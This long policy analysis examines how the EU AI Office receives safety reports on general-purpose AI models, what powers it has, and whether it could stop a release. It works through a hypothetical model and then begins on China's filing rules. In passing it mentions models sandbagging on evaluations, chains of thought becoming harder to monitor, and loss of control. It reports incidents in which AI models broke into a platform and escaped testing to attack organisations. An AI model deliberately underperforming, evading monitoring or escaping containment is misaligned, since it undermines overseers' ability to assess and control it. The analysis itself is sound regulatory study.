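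The AI Office seems to have a working list of providers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. It is unclear whether the AI Office identified these providers from their notices or from its own research. Notices may also be missing for some models released before August 2025, whose providers still have time to comply.

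Trade secrets could be a good reason to leave Heron off a public list in January, when competitors don't know that Larkfield is planning the model, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold the name of a model that anyone in the EU can already buy.

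## What a safety report to the EU AI Office contains

The AI Office needs more than Larkfield's January notice to learn what Heron can do. It can ask for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires, and companies that have signed the Code of Practice also send it a Framework and a Model Report without being asked.

### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Annex XI of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. According to the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, Section 1 applies to all providers except those with the open-source exemption, and Section 2 applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Section 1 covers basic facts such as the model's size, training data, computing power and energy use. Section 2 covers the evaluations and their results, adversarial testing, and how the software around the model fits together. The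 duty to carry out those evaluations comes from Article 55.

Signatories follow the Code's version of these lists. For Section 1, they fill in the *Model Documentation Form*, and the AI Office must give the legal basis and purpose of any request for its contents. For Section 2, they follow Measure 10.1 of the Code's safety chapter, which the European Commission published in July 2025. They must describe in detail the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards, and how the model fits into larger systems. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they can wait to compile those records until the AI Office asks for them.

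| Document | Who produces it | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Annex XI Section 1 | All providers, apart from those with the open-source exemption | On request |
| Technical documentation, Annex XI Section 2 | Providers of systemic-risk models | On request |
| Framework | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | Within five business days after the company confirms it |
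| Model Report | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | By release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later |

### The Framework

A company writes its Framework before it has finished testing the model, and sometimes before it has trained it. Under Measure 1.1 the document must include:

- the points in a model's development at which the company runs lighter tests;
- the criteria by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and the reasons for them;
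- the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- how the company will update the Framework.

The acceptance criteria largely determine whether a model's risks count as acceptable. For each risk, a company normally defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A very simple hacking tier for Larkfield might start at 16 of the 40 planted flaws. The Code also requires a safety margin, because testers may not elicit the model's full capability, the model may improve later, and safeguards may fail. If Larkfield chose a margin of 6, it would add the next tier's safeguards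 once a model exploited 10 flaws. Heron exploited 6 in Larkfield's own tests, so it would not trigger those safeguards.

Larkfield chooses the test, the tier and the margin itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions it has little power over, and that providers don't have to disclose such choices as choices. The second objection is too strong for signatories, who have to justify their criteria in the Framework and explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed. But a rival of Larkfield's could use different programs and set a different threshold, and an official would then struggle to compare the two companies. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would show these choices while leaving companies free to make them. This would at least make comparison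 easier.

Frameworks can also contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company may want to proceed because competitors have released potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office told signatories in July 2026 to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The clauses have some logic, since a second dangerous model may add little to the harm that the first already makes possible. But if two companies both have such a clause, each can use the other's release to justify its own, and their tiers no longer restrain either company.

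The Framework must also assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Larkfield could make its head of research responsible for managing Heron's risks, but to be presumed compliant, it would need a different executive to monitor them, who isn't also in charge of research or products. Companies without a framework can consult *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the evaluation organisation METR wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the Code, but also on California's frontier AI law, so a company might be able to use much of the same document in both jurisdictions.

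### The risks and the testing standards

Signatories have to look for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever they find, they must always assess four risks that the Code specifies:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
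- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Companies must define capability tiers for these four. For another risk, such as discrimination, they may use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

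Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests. Results should be accurate within the test, apply to the real world, and be reproducible by other researchers. Testers must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers they are worried about could, and give it the kind of tools its users are likely to give it. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The testing team needs relevant expertise, and the qualifications suggested in the Code include a PhD or three years' experience in the field. The team also needs enough computing power, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

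Larkfield's testers didn't meet this standard, because a serious attacker would have given Heron the debugger and the retries that they left out.

Larkfield couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors test the same way. The Code requires elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice here means the methods that providers already accept as the best. This requirement stops the whole industry from settling on a low standard. It also makes the standard vague, because a company and the AI Office may disagree about what the state of the art is at a given time.

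### What goes into the Model Report

Commitment 7 of the Code covers the Model Report, and its first five measures set out the contents.

**Measure 7.1** requires Larkfield to outline Heron's architecture, its training method and data, its abilities and tendencies, and how it differs from Larkfield's other models. Larkfield must list the versions it will release or use, and explain how it expects people to use Heron. This includes any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which matters more as AI does more of the research. Larkfield must also specify how it intends Heron to behave: which principles it should follow, which take priority, what it should refuse, and what standing instructions it receives before each conversation. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, this formalises what developers increasingly do already, as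 OpenAI does with its Model Spec and Anthropic with its constitution for Claude.

**Measure 7.2** requires the company to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. This is the report's central argument, and the rest mostly supports it. Larkfield would write that Heron's score of 6 is below the tier even with the margin, and explain why it chose that tier and margin. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, such as customers connecting Heron to better hacking tools. Finally, it describes how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or other outsiders influenced the decision.

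Under **Measure 7.3**, the company must describe how it identified the risks and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It must compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain the tasks, scoring and elicitation.

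The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Five is not many. Suppose a software bug spoiled 4 of Heron's 40 attempts. The chance that a random five would include none of them is

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.57,

so the official would more likely than not see nothing wrong. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company has to add any particular attempts that matter for understanding the risk.

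The same measure covers security and safeguards, including the safeguards' limitations. The company says which thieves and other attackers it wants to keep out and how its protections would stop them. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ. This outline may be as useful as the test results to officials trying to plan ahead, though companies can change their plans.

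**Measure 7.4** requires the company to include any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, subject to confidentiality, and to explain why it chose those evaluators. The Code generally requires independent evaluators to test the model before release, in addition to the company's own team, but the company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified. If Larkfield found nobody after keeping a public call open for 20 business days, it would have to justify the lack of outside testing in its report. It would also have to allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether Heron's risks were acceptable, and a margin of 6 might then seem too small.

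**Measure 7.5** requires the company to tell the AI Office about anything in its work that materially changes the risks in general, not only those of the individual model. The Code's examples include much more efficient architectures, new ways to improve capabilities, and better methods for training across scattered computers. Another example is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become harder for people to read. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

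A company may be able to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it is no more capable than an earlier model that went through the whole process or was on the market before the Code came out. The company must run lighter benchmarks and have no reason to expect materially greater risk. It can then skip outside evaluation and the regular six-monthly updates, but it has to justify the comparison in the Model Report. This should help with small, cheap versions of an existing model, but not with a new model that is clearly more capable than any the company has assessed before.

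### Updates, redactions and delays

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been seriously weakened. New tools, further training, more computing power at the time of use, better test methods, and serious incidents can all be grounds. When the outside experts get 19 out of 40, Heron is past Larkfield's tier even without the safety margin. Larkfield must then redo its assessment and update the report within a reasonable time. If it can't show that the risks are acceptable with Heron's current safeguards, it must strengthen them, and restrict or withdraw Heron if necessary.

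A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one in less than a month.

Measure 7.7 requires companies to give the AI Office access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market". The report must be unredacted unless redactions "are required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject", so companies cannot black out passages to protect trade secrets. The national security exception could matter a good deal, because most of the leading signatories are American and some of the most worrying tests concern weapons. If a company used its government's classified questions to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the law might forbid it to share the details with the AI Office.

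A company can also deliver the report late, "by up to 15 business days", but "only if the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith". It must then send an interim report "without delay", containing only what Measures 7.2 and 7.5 require, which is the company's reasons for going ahead and any wider changes in risk. The company can send the full test results, the samples and the description of the safeguards later. The AI Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for it for up to three weeks after launch.

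### From notification to the first update

Heron's calendar might look like this if Larkfield launches on Monday 17 August and uses all the time it has. Business days are counted as Monday to Friday, with no adjustment for public holidays.

| Date | What Larkfield does | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Notifies the Commission | An estimate of training compute |
| 23 February | Confirms its Framework, four weeks after notifying | – |
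| 2 March | Gives access to the Framework, five business days later | The Framework |
| 1 April to 11 June | Trains Heron and runs lighter tests along the way | – |
| 12 June to 9 July | Runs the main evaluations for 20 business days | – |
| 10 July to 14 August | Estimates the risks, checks the safeguards, decides to proceed and writes the report | – |
| 17 August | Launches Heron | The Model Report, or an interim report |
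| 7 September | Reaches the end of the 15-business-day delay | The full Model Report, if late |
| 17 February | Reaches the six-month deadline | An updated Model Report, if Heron has changed and is still among Larkfield's most capable models |

The AI Office has 24 weeks to read the Framework before launch, but the Framework contains no results for Heron, which doesn't exist for most of that time. The Code doesn't require Larkfield to send the Model Report in advance, so it could upload the report a minute before opening Heron to customers.

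Companies must confirm their Framework at least two weeks before release. This rule matters little for Larkfield, but it could matter for a company that crosses the compute threshold late. That company could confirm its Framework exactly two weeks before release and take another five business days to send it, so the AI Office would receive it only about one week before release.

The AI Office may also receive updates after a change is released. If Larkfield adds a debugger to Heron in October and this materially changes what Heron can do, Larkfield has to finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. But it then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report, so officials might first read about the debugger after customers have used it for several days.

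In practice, the AI Office may learn more before a release than these deadlines require. The European Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff during the year before enforcement began, and a sensible company would probably discuss a worrying result well before launch. The AI Office can also request documents earlier. Still, officials can't count on receiving the Model Report in time to read it before release, let alone run their own tests. The experts who chaired the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, which would help it review reports faster but wouldn't make them arrive sooner.

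### The objections to the drafts

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code over three rounds of consultation. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants sent over 1,600 written submissions. Companies complained about the paperwork and about having to give outside evaluators access to their models.

The experts partly addressed the first complaint. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final version has ten. The third draft also dropped key performance indicators, which would have measured how well companies met their commitments, but sharpened the reporting commitments in exchange. The final text lets companies cover closely related models in one report, refer to documents already sent, and reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Small and medium-sized companies can give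 less detail.

These concessions help a company with many similar models more than one that keeps improving its best model, because every material improvement calls for another assessment. Repeated assessments are a burden in an industry that constantly releases updates, but they seem hard to avoid when giving a model a debugger and a few retries can more than triple its hacking score.

Giving outside evaluators access is more difficult, because they need a version of the model with few safeguards, which is also the version a company would least want to lose. Otherwise they would measure the safeguards instead of what the model can do. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have adequate security and to agree to protect the confidential information they need to see. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators access free of charge, but it can have them work on its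 premises or on hardware it provides. It can delay publication of their findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. But it can't train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

This seems a fair bargain, but the exception for companies that find no qualified evaluator could become a loophole. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, and in July 2026 it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict criteria would make outside tests more trustworthy, but they would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators, so more companies could truthfully say they had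 found none who qualified.

Others think the Code relies too much on trusting companies. Uuk describes an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results.

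### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small or specialised, and signing doesn't mean they have a systemic-risk model to report on. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work lined up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

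Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code* quotes a statement in which xAI called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. xAI is in the same position as the full signatories on safety reports, but it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

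Meta is not on the list. It refused to sign in 2025, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax are not on the list either. These absences matter most for powerful models that people in the EU can use or download, because no Framework or Model Report under the Code will cover them.

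Companies that refuse to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission requires them to tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the law. They could do this with a gap analysis, which compares their own measures with the Code's. A company in Meta's position might use its own tests for biological risks and explain why they are at least as good as what Appendix 3 requires. Like signatories, these companies must report without waiting for a request, but they don't have to follow the Model Report's format, and the Commission's FAQ sets no deadline tied to a model's release.

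The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. For signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they keep to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect smaller fines as well as lighter scrutiny. Signing is probably easier for a company that already runs serious tests, since it would have to explain its methods to the AI Office anyway.

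Until August 2026, the Commission treated signatories of the Code that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then have to prove their compliance in the same way as Meta.

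## What the AI Office can demand, and whether it can stop a release

Companies decide most of what goes into the reports that the AI Office reads, whether or not they have signed the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand answers, test models, request changes and impose fines. But a company needs no approval to release a model in the EU, so the Commission can stop a release only if it finds grounds to intervene in time.

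### From a question to a fine

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must specify what the provider has to supply, why and by when, and must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write. For Heron, an official could ask which tools Larkfield's testers gave the model and whether they let it retry.

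If the answers don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test a systemic-risk model without requesting documents first, especially after an alert from the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's text. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel raise an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk.

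Article 93 goes further and lets the Commission request measures. According to the European Commission's text, it can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text requires more evidence to ask Larkfield for a better filter than to ask it to take Heron off the market. In practice, a court would surely expect strong evidence for a recall.

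The AI Office may talk to the provider before requesting anything. Larkfield might offer to give a version of Heron with a debugger only to vetted customers. Christoph notes that the Commission could make that promise binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

These measures are requests under the Act, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The ceiling is the same for breaking the Act's rules, mishandling an information request, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested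 measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, and it must first send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

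A fine comes only after a breach, so before a release it can only deter. A company that expects a new model to raise its turnover by much more than 3% might take the risk, though it would also have to consider a recall.

### How deep the access goes

The implementing regulation covers access to models in much more detail than the Act. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and to have every level of access that the provider's employees have. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider may not impose limits that seriously impede it. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so Larkfield couldn't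 comply by offering a connection too slow for testing.

The access testers need depends on what they are testing. An API would probably be enough to raise Heron's score from 6 to 19, since that took only a debugger and some retries. But if Larkfield planned to publish the weights, officials would want to know how easily someone could train Heron to stop refusing harmful requests, and they would need the weights to test that properly.

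The Commission may also require a provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise Larkfield could read the test questions and train Heron to do well, or badly, on them. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a technology industry association's response to the draft regulation, objected that providers need logs to meet the Act's cybersecurity duties. The objection is serious because, without logs, Larkfield might have no record of a thief copying Heron's weights through an evaluator's account. The final text allows the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require, but the Commission judges how far that is.

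The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing. It can invite applications and keep a standing list, use ordinary public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and commit to confidentiality. Larkfield can submit reasoned objections to an expert but can't veto one.

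CCIA Europe was particularly unhappy about the panel. The panel's members can raise the alert that leads to an evaluation, and the Commission could then appoint one of them to carry it out. An expert who has just warned that Heron is dangerous may find it hard to report that it isn't. But excluding the whole panel would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators. A simple compromise would be to exclude only the members who supported the alert.

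### The urgent order

One paragraph of the implementing regulation gives the Commission a power close to a veto. Before it opens proceedings against a provider, the Commission may issue an urgent order, called an interim measure, that can keep a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation.

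Officials therefore can't stop a release just because they think the model is too dangerous. If Larkfield had notified, tested and reported Heron properly, they would have to identify a duty that it had broken. The best candidate is the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If Heron can exploit 19 of the 40 flaws and its filters are easy to get round, the Commission could plausibly argue that Larkfield hasn't mitigated the risk. Its case would be much weaker if the filters had held up in testing and officials merely doubted that they would last.

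CCIA Europe thinks the Commission had no right to give itself this power. It argued that EU law provides for such orders only against AI systems, not the models inside them, and that an implementing regulation can't add to the law it implements. It also complained that providers would get no hearing. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, viewed the draft as a whole much more favourably, arguing that it provided legal certainty and would help the EU hold providers accountable. The final regulation kept the urgent order and did not add a hearing.

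The industry's legal argument has some force. The two provisions the regulation cites as its basis concern how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings over fines, and neither mentions keeping a model off the market. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction, so an urgent order only lets it use that power earlier. The courts would have to settle this if a provider challenged an order. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an urgent order among the grounds for a fine. If Larkfield launched Heron despite an urgent order, the Commission would presumably have to fine it for the original breach, or request the same restriction under Article 93 and fine it for ignoring that request.

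Competition law suggests how often the Commission might use such a power. In June 2026 it imposed interim measures on Meta in a case about rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, only the second such decision under the EU's 2003 competition regulation (European Commission, 2026). According to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the Commission opened its investigation in December 2025, sent objections in February and April, and issued the order on 9 June. Steptoe considers this fast, though it took about six months. The AI regulation doesn't require those intermediate steps, so the Commission could issue an urgent order within days if the evidence were ready. But because it has used the comparable competition power so rarely, it probably won't use this one lightly.

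### Whether the Commission could stop Heron before launch

In Heron's calendar, Larkfield notifies on 26 January, finishes training on 11 June and launches on 17 August. If all these powers had applied throughout, the Commission could have used them before the launch, because it considers that some duties already apply while a company develops a model for the market. How early it used them would have depended on when officials decided to look.

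The table compares two starting points. In it, Larkfield has two weeks to answer each request, or one week to give officials access to Heron if they have already seen its documents. Testing takes the 20 business days given in the Code. These periods are assumptions, because the Commission sets its deadlines case by case.

| Step | Officials act when training ends | Officials wait for Larkfield's test results |
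|---|---|---|
| Request documents | Not needed | 10 July |
| Receive documents | Not needed | 24 July |
| Get access to Heron | 25 June | 31 July |
| Finish testing | 23 July | 28 August |
| Position relative to launch | 25 days before | 11 days after |

If officials acted in June, they would learn about the score of 19 in time to press Larkfield for better safeguards. But they would have to choose Heron for testing based on a compute estimate, a Framework and perhaps some lighter tests done during training, before anyone had a final result. If they waited for Larkfield's own result, they would see a reassuring 6 out of 40 and have less reason to investigate. By the time they discovered the problem, customers would have been using Heron for 11 days.

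Evidence could also come from inside the company. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. An engineer might tell officials in July that Larkfield's testers had left out the debugger to save time. That would suggest that Larkfield had breached its duty to evaluate Heron properly, and it might justify an urgent order without a full evaluation. A breach would be even easier to show if a company had never notified the Commission, though officials would also need evidence of an urgent risk.

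An order would cover only the EU market. If Larkfield published Heron's weights in another country, people in the EU could still get a copy. CCIA Europe warned that urgent orders could be technically unworkable for open-source models, which is largely true once the weights are published. An order could work before publication if Larkfield chose to withhold the weights everywhere.

### The first requests and what followed

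The European Commission describes the AI Office's informal dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where these aren't enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

The first formal requests nevertheless went out within about three weeks, under the title "Simple request for information". Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quotes a spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports instead that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright, while some developers of the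 most advanced models got questions about security. The two accounts are compatible if the spokesman was counting companies across all the topics. That reading would also fit the additional questions for systemic-risk providers that Mätzler describes.

According to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models, both digitally and physically, from theft by people or by AI;
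- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The copyright requests went to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data, or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She said some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. A company that got no request may have already answered the same questions informally, so the lack of a request doesn't show that officials trust it or have overlooked it.

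Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine. Article 101 doesn't distinguish between first and second requests, so the second looks more like a courtesy than a legal requirement.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

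In October the Commission sent both companies further questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. An agency report in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) covered the demand on 12 October, and Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin that week.

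By early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission can impose fines through such proceedings, but it can test a model or request safeguards without them. There is no public sign that it has done either.

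It also faces a legal obstacle, because both incidents happened during testing and the Act generally exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

OpenAI had admitted its breach in July, so the Commission didn't have to discover it, yet officials were still reading the company's answers five months later. The powers were new, and the companies presumably needed time to reply. But Larkfield would have launched Heron about two months after training ended, well before officials working at that speed could have finished.

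Christoph points to a similar pattern under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the first duties taking effect, and then against several other platforms, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the investigations still made platforms take the law more seriously. Investigations may well have the same effect on AI companies, though they would influence the companies' general practices more than any particular release.

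### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Most staffing figures in the public debate are targets. The Code's chairs wanted 100 safety staff, and Pour Demain wants 160 supervisors by 2030. Christoph considers the AI Office understaffed. It has fewer people than the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, and the Digital Omnibus, as it stood in May 2026, would also make it responsible for many AI systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model.

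The Commission responds that by August it had "established the structures and competencies needed for using enforcement powers". The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can call on the panel and hire evaluators. These outsiders can run tests, but officials still have to decide which models to test, judge the results and defend any order in court.

A rough calculation partly supports both sides. The Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts 103 to 306 models above the compute threshold by the end of 2028, so a staff of 160 would have between about half a person and one and a half people per model. They would also have to handle documentation and copyright for all the smaller models. That is far too few people to investigate every model, but it could be enough to examine the five or ten most capable ones each year in depth, if officials were willing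 to give the rest only a quick look.

Extra staff would also need the means to check what companies tell them, a demand made in the open letter that Uuk describes. Its signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### Whether the EU should require permission

China's filing procedure works more like a permission system in practice, and the EU requires permission for other dangerous products. A company generally can't sell a new medicine in the EU until a public authority has assessed the evidence from its trials. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified the design. In these industries the maker knows much more than the customer, and a recall comes too late for the first people who get hurt. The same is true of a model that can break into hospital networks.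 The case for requiring permission is in one respect stronger for AI, because a manufacturer can ground its aircraft, but Larkfield couldn't recall published weights.

Requiring permission would also shift the burden of proof from the Commission to the developer. At present the Commission must find a breach before it can issue an urgent order. Under a permission rule, Larkfield would have to show that Heron was safe enough, and Heron would stay off the market until Larkfield could explain why its testers had left out the debugger.

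But regulators know much better how to test medicines and aircraft. A clinical trial measures what a substance does to patients with a particular disease, and aviation authorities base their standards on decades of accident investigations. Heron has no single intended use and no agreed pass mark, and its hacking score triples when someone adds a debugger. A medicine also stays chemically the same after approval, while Larkfield may want to update Heron every few weeks. Officials would have to decide which updates needed a new approval, and requiring it for too many would delay useful security fixes.

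Requiring approval before release would also delay new models. The European Medicines Agency's standard assessment of a new medicine takes up to 210 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. If Larkfield applied on 14 August and the assessment of Heron took 210 days, the decision would come on 12 March. By then Larkfield might have a better model, and European companies would have spent seven months without a tool that hackers elsewhere could use against them. Large developers could withstand the wait more easily than small ones.

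Approval can also give false reassurance. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving part of the safety work to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. An AI Office with few testers would depend on developers at least as heavily. Its approval would make Larkfield's figure of 6 out of 40 look officially verified.

For now, a waiting period seems better than full authorisation. The Commission already uses one for large mergers. Companies notify the Commission and wait for its decision, normally for 25 working days in the first phase, and if the Commission misses the deadline, the merger can go ahead. A similar rule for AI could require providers to submit the Model Report 20 working days before release. If Larkfield finished its report on 14 August, Heron would launch on 11 September, about four weeks later than planned. Officials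 would have time to read the report, ask about the missing debugger and prepare an urgent order if necessary, but they wouldn't have to certify that Heron was safe. Signatories could accept a waiting period through a revision of the Code, but imposing it on Meta and other companies outside the Code would probably require amending the Act.

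## Who must file with Chinese authorities, and how the procedure runs

In China, a company usually cannot release a new chatbot to the public until officials have tested it and put it on a list. This restriction is much clearer in practice than in the written rules, which require the company to assess its service and file its algorithm under provisions that regulators first wrote for news feeds and online forums.

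### Three layers of rules

The oldest rules cover recommendation algorithms and have been in force since March 2022. According to Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), the CAC shares responsibility for them with other bodies, including the industry ministry. The rules apply to algorithms that choose or rank what people see online, such as those in short-video feeds, search results and online shops. They also mention algorithms that generate content, as the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) point out in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, so they applied to some generative AI before ChatGPT existed.

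Under Article 24 of these rules, some providers must file their algorithms by submitting their name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information they propose to publish. They have ten working days after the service starts to do this. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, infers in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that regulators conceived of filing as a simple registration after launch. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the filing procedures. The lawyers' accounts are still the best public evidence of how these procedures work.

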